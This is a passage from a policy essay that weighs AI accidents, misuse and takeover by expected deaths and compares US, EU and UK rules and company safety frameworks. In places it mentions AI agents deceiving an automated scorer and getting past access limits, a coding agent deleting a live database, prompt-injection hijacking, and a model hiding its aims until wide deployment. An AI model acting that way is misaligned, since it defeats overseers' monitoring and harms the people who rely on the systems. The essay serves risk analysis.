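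The essay also doesn't specify which urgent harms it refers to, or how much harm the time saved would prevent. Keeping paper procedures in hospitals might save many more lives than another report on chatbot errors, although both deal with present technology.

Firm evidence is still valuable. A regulator who requires better driver monitoring can count crashes before and after, and withdraw the rule if it fails. Rules meant to prevent an AI takeover may produce no such feedback until it is too late to use. But the evidence for present harms is firmer partly because those harms have already happened, so requiring equally firm evidence of takeover before acting would rule out preventing it.

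Preparing for either risk also takes time. Research on controlling AI may take years to produce anything useful, and rebuilding a manual fallback that has decayed may take years too.

It is less clear whether public attention is a fixed quantity. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms. People can worry about both at once, but a Senate committee that spends a day on outages can't spend the same day on deceptive models. Money and staff can also be only partly shifted between the two problems, since an engineer who tests air traffic routers would need years of training to study deception by AI models.

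Even someone who accepts all the invented numbers should not necessarily spend everything on preventing takeover, because the first researcher on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. But in the example, the return on control research would have to fall 80-fold before extra money did more good preventing accidents.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The same comparison can include misuse. In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers cause a blackout. If people died at the same rate as in New York's 2003 blackout, it would kill about 13,000 over two weeks. With a made-up 1 per cent chance of such an attack each year, the expected toll would be 130 deaths a year.

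Better estimates exist for epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

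| Harm | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5%, invented | 1,000 | 50 | 10, if effort cuts the risk by 20% |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | 1%, invented | 13,000 | 130 | 13, if effort cuts the risk by 10% |
| Epidemic that people cause | 1.5%, median expert | At least 100,000 | At least 1,500 | At least 1,100, if the risk falls to 0.4% |
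| Takeover | 0.01%, invented | 8 billion | 800,000 | 800, if effort cuts the risk by 0.1% |

The last column doesn't show value for money, because the safeguards against epidemics might cost far more or less than the other programmes. The experts' figures are also opinions. But someone who gives AI takeover no weight could still accept those figures and conclude that biological weapons deserve more effort than ordinary accidents.

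Defences against misuse may also be less effective than expected, because attackers adapt. If one company's model refuses to help, an attacker can try another. Accidents, such as a faulty router flooding a network, involve no attacker trying to get around the defences.

### What American laws count as catastrophic

Lawmakers have made their own choices about which harms matter most. One test of those choices is a hypothetical case in which a hospital group's triage system, built on one of the most powerful models, mistakenly sends patients home and 100 of them die. Nobody has altered or attacked the model since its developer released it, and it stays under its operators' control throughout.

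California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", those that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. The model must contribute to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

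- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The hospital failure is large enough to qualify but meets none of these conditions. A mistaken diagnosis isn't murder, and the listed crimes don't include negligent killing.

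SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, even to one person, but the law doesn't define loss of control. A lawyer might argue that the term covers an agent that deleted a hospital's records against instructions, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers a system that gave bad advice when users asked for advice.

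New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that replaced this threshold with California's definition, including its three conditions, so the hospital failure is outside this law too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also does not count a fall in share prices as damage, so a market crash alone could not reach the threshold.

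From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The state opened its reporting portal, which the public can also use, on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law counts developers as large if their yearly revenue is above $500 million, so this penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

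DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident. This is sensible advice for companies that have 72 hours to report an incident, but a bug could kill 100 people without being an incident they have to report.

These definitions could also miss early signs of loss of control. The July breach at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, and the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer in the process, so a regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the incident had to be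 reported.

Neither state compares expected losses. The only requirement about likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and a disaster that kills 51 people is in the same class as one that kills everyone. A better justification for excluding ordinary failures is that other laws already deal with them. Patients can sue a hospital, and regulators oversee medical devices. But those laws mostly deal with one hospital or one device at a time, so they might not cover a fault in a model that hundreds of hospitals share.

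### What European rules count

The European Union's AI Act defines risk in a way that is closer to expected loss. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, describes risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, though the Act doesn't give a formula for combining them.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than the American definitions do. It covers any incident or malfunction that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of several harms, including a single death or serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. The hospital failure clearly qualifies. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider of the hospital's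 software would have to report the deaths once the rules for those systems apply.

An outage that kills nobody has to meet a higher standard, because disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". A nationwide blackout that ends the next morning is arguably reversible, though it might still count if it seriously damaged property. DLA Piper (2025) warns that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to know what to report.

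Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how they can meet them, and its safety chapter applies to the models, not to the systems that other companies build on them. CSET, the research centre that published Arnold and Toner's brief, lists four risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
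- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Accidents are not on this list, but developers must also look for other large-scale risks. The code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical sectors (ALLAI, 2025). *Recital 110*, part of the Act's introduction, states that a model's reliability affects such risks. So a developer must always check whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but must assess the danger of hospitals relying on a faulty model only if it has first identified that danger.

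The code is more demanding after something has gone wrong. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. They must also analyse the root cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days, and that reports should include data on near misses that may be connected to the incident. This data could help a regulator notice a shared weakness before it causes a disaster, but the regulator would receive it only after a first serious incident.

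### Company frameworks and a national risk register

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold. Its April 2025 version, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also focuses on catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research.

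Neither framework covers the hospital failure, and lowering the threshold for deaths would not change that. Both companies decide which safeguards a model needs mainly by testing its capabilities, on the assumption that a more capable model can do more harm. The triage system kills people because it isn't capable enough, so a test for dangerous capabilities would tend to make it look safe.

Britain's national risk register scores dangers such as pandemics, cyberattacks and power failures by likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition gives AI failure no score. It describes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that develops gradually, and leaves chronic risks off its main chart. A national blackout caused by a faulty AI system would fall under the entry for power failure. That is mostly good enough for emergency planners, since people need water and heat whatever caused the blackout. But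 separate scores for power, communications and banking make it easy to overlook the possibility that one AI provider could bring down all three.

Registers of this kind are also a poor guide to extreme risks. In the 2020 edition, the top level of impact covered any event with more than 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed 1,001 people and an AI takeover that killed everyone would get the same impact score, and the accident would rank higher because it is more likely, even though the takeover has the greater expected loss. This ranking makes some sense for emergency planning, since no emergency response would be possible after an extinction, but officials shouldn't use it to divide a budget for prevention.

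| Law or framework | Threshold | Does the hospital failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, plus one of three kinds of behaviour | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | No |
| EU "serious incident" | One death | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Four risks that developers must always assess, plus any others they identify | Afterwards, yes; beforehand, only if the developer identifies the risk |
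| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous abilities | No |
| Britain's risk register, 2023 | No score for AI failure | Only through its effects |

American law and the companies' frameworks therefore already prioritize weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Accidents from dependence on AI get more attention in Europe and from the agencies that regulate each industry.

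### Measures that reduce several risks

Some safeguards help against more than one danger. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. The measure with the most support was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed would be effective. For independent audits before a model's release, the range was 62 to 87 per cent. These are opinions about what would work, given before most companies had any experience with AI agents.

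Limiting what agents can access is probably the most widely useful measure. If PocketOS's coding agent had held a token that worked only in the test environment, it could not have deleted the live database. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection gets only that agent's permissions. An agent that acts against its operators has to find a way past the limits, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. The July agents found ways past several limits, so limits work best when people also monitor the agents.

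Tested fallbacks help against accidents and many cyberattacks, including the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015. They also make it easier to regain control of a misbehaving system, because a hospital that can run on paper for a week can keep treating patients while its AI is switched off. Fallbacks don't stop copies of the system running elsewhere, and they offer very little protection against a pathogen.

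Incident reporting could help with all three dangers if investigators share what they learn. But the exclusions in California and New York mean developers needn't report many ordinary failures there, and both states exempt reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. These may be too late and too vague to help a hospital that uses the same model as another hospital where patients died.

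Releasing updates in stages helps prevent accidents but can make misuse easier. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when an update fixes a security flaw, the other 99 per cent stay exposed while engineers check for problems, so managers have to judge each time which danger is greater. Releasing a new AI model in stages may reveal dangerous behaviour while few copies are running, though a model that was hiding its aims would wait until it was in wide use.

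| Measure | Accidents from dependence | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agents' access | Helps | Helps if an attacker hijacks an agent | Helps |
| Tested fallbacks | Helps | Helps against cyberattacks | Makes it easier to switch a system off |
| Incident reporting | Helps if ordinary failures count | Helps | Helps |
| Staged updates | Helps | Can harm by delaying security fixes | Helps a little |
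| Testing triage software on a hospital's own patients | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Training models to refuse requests about weapons | No effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Detecting whether a model hides its aims | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

A shared measure can save fewer lives than a measure aimed at one risk, for the same money. Suppose a programme to limit agents' access costs the same as each of the two programmes in the first example, and cuts the accident risk by 15 per cent and the takeover risk by 0.05 per cent. It saves about 408 expected lives a year, about 400 by reducing the takeover risk and 7.5 by reducing the accident risk. The programme aimed only at takeover saves 800. If there is no risk of takeover, the shared programme saves 7.5 lives a year and the one aimed only at accidents saves 10.

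The shared programme saves the most lives only if the yearly chance of takeover is between about one in 1.6 million and one in 530,000. Outside that range, it is still a reasonable second choice for both sides. It gives a minister who doubts that takeover is possible three-quarters of the accident prevention she wants, and a colleague who fears takeover half of the protection he wants. A divided government would therefore do well to start with limits on agents' access. But if the colleague is right about the risk, stopping there would result in nearly 400 more expected deaths a year.
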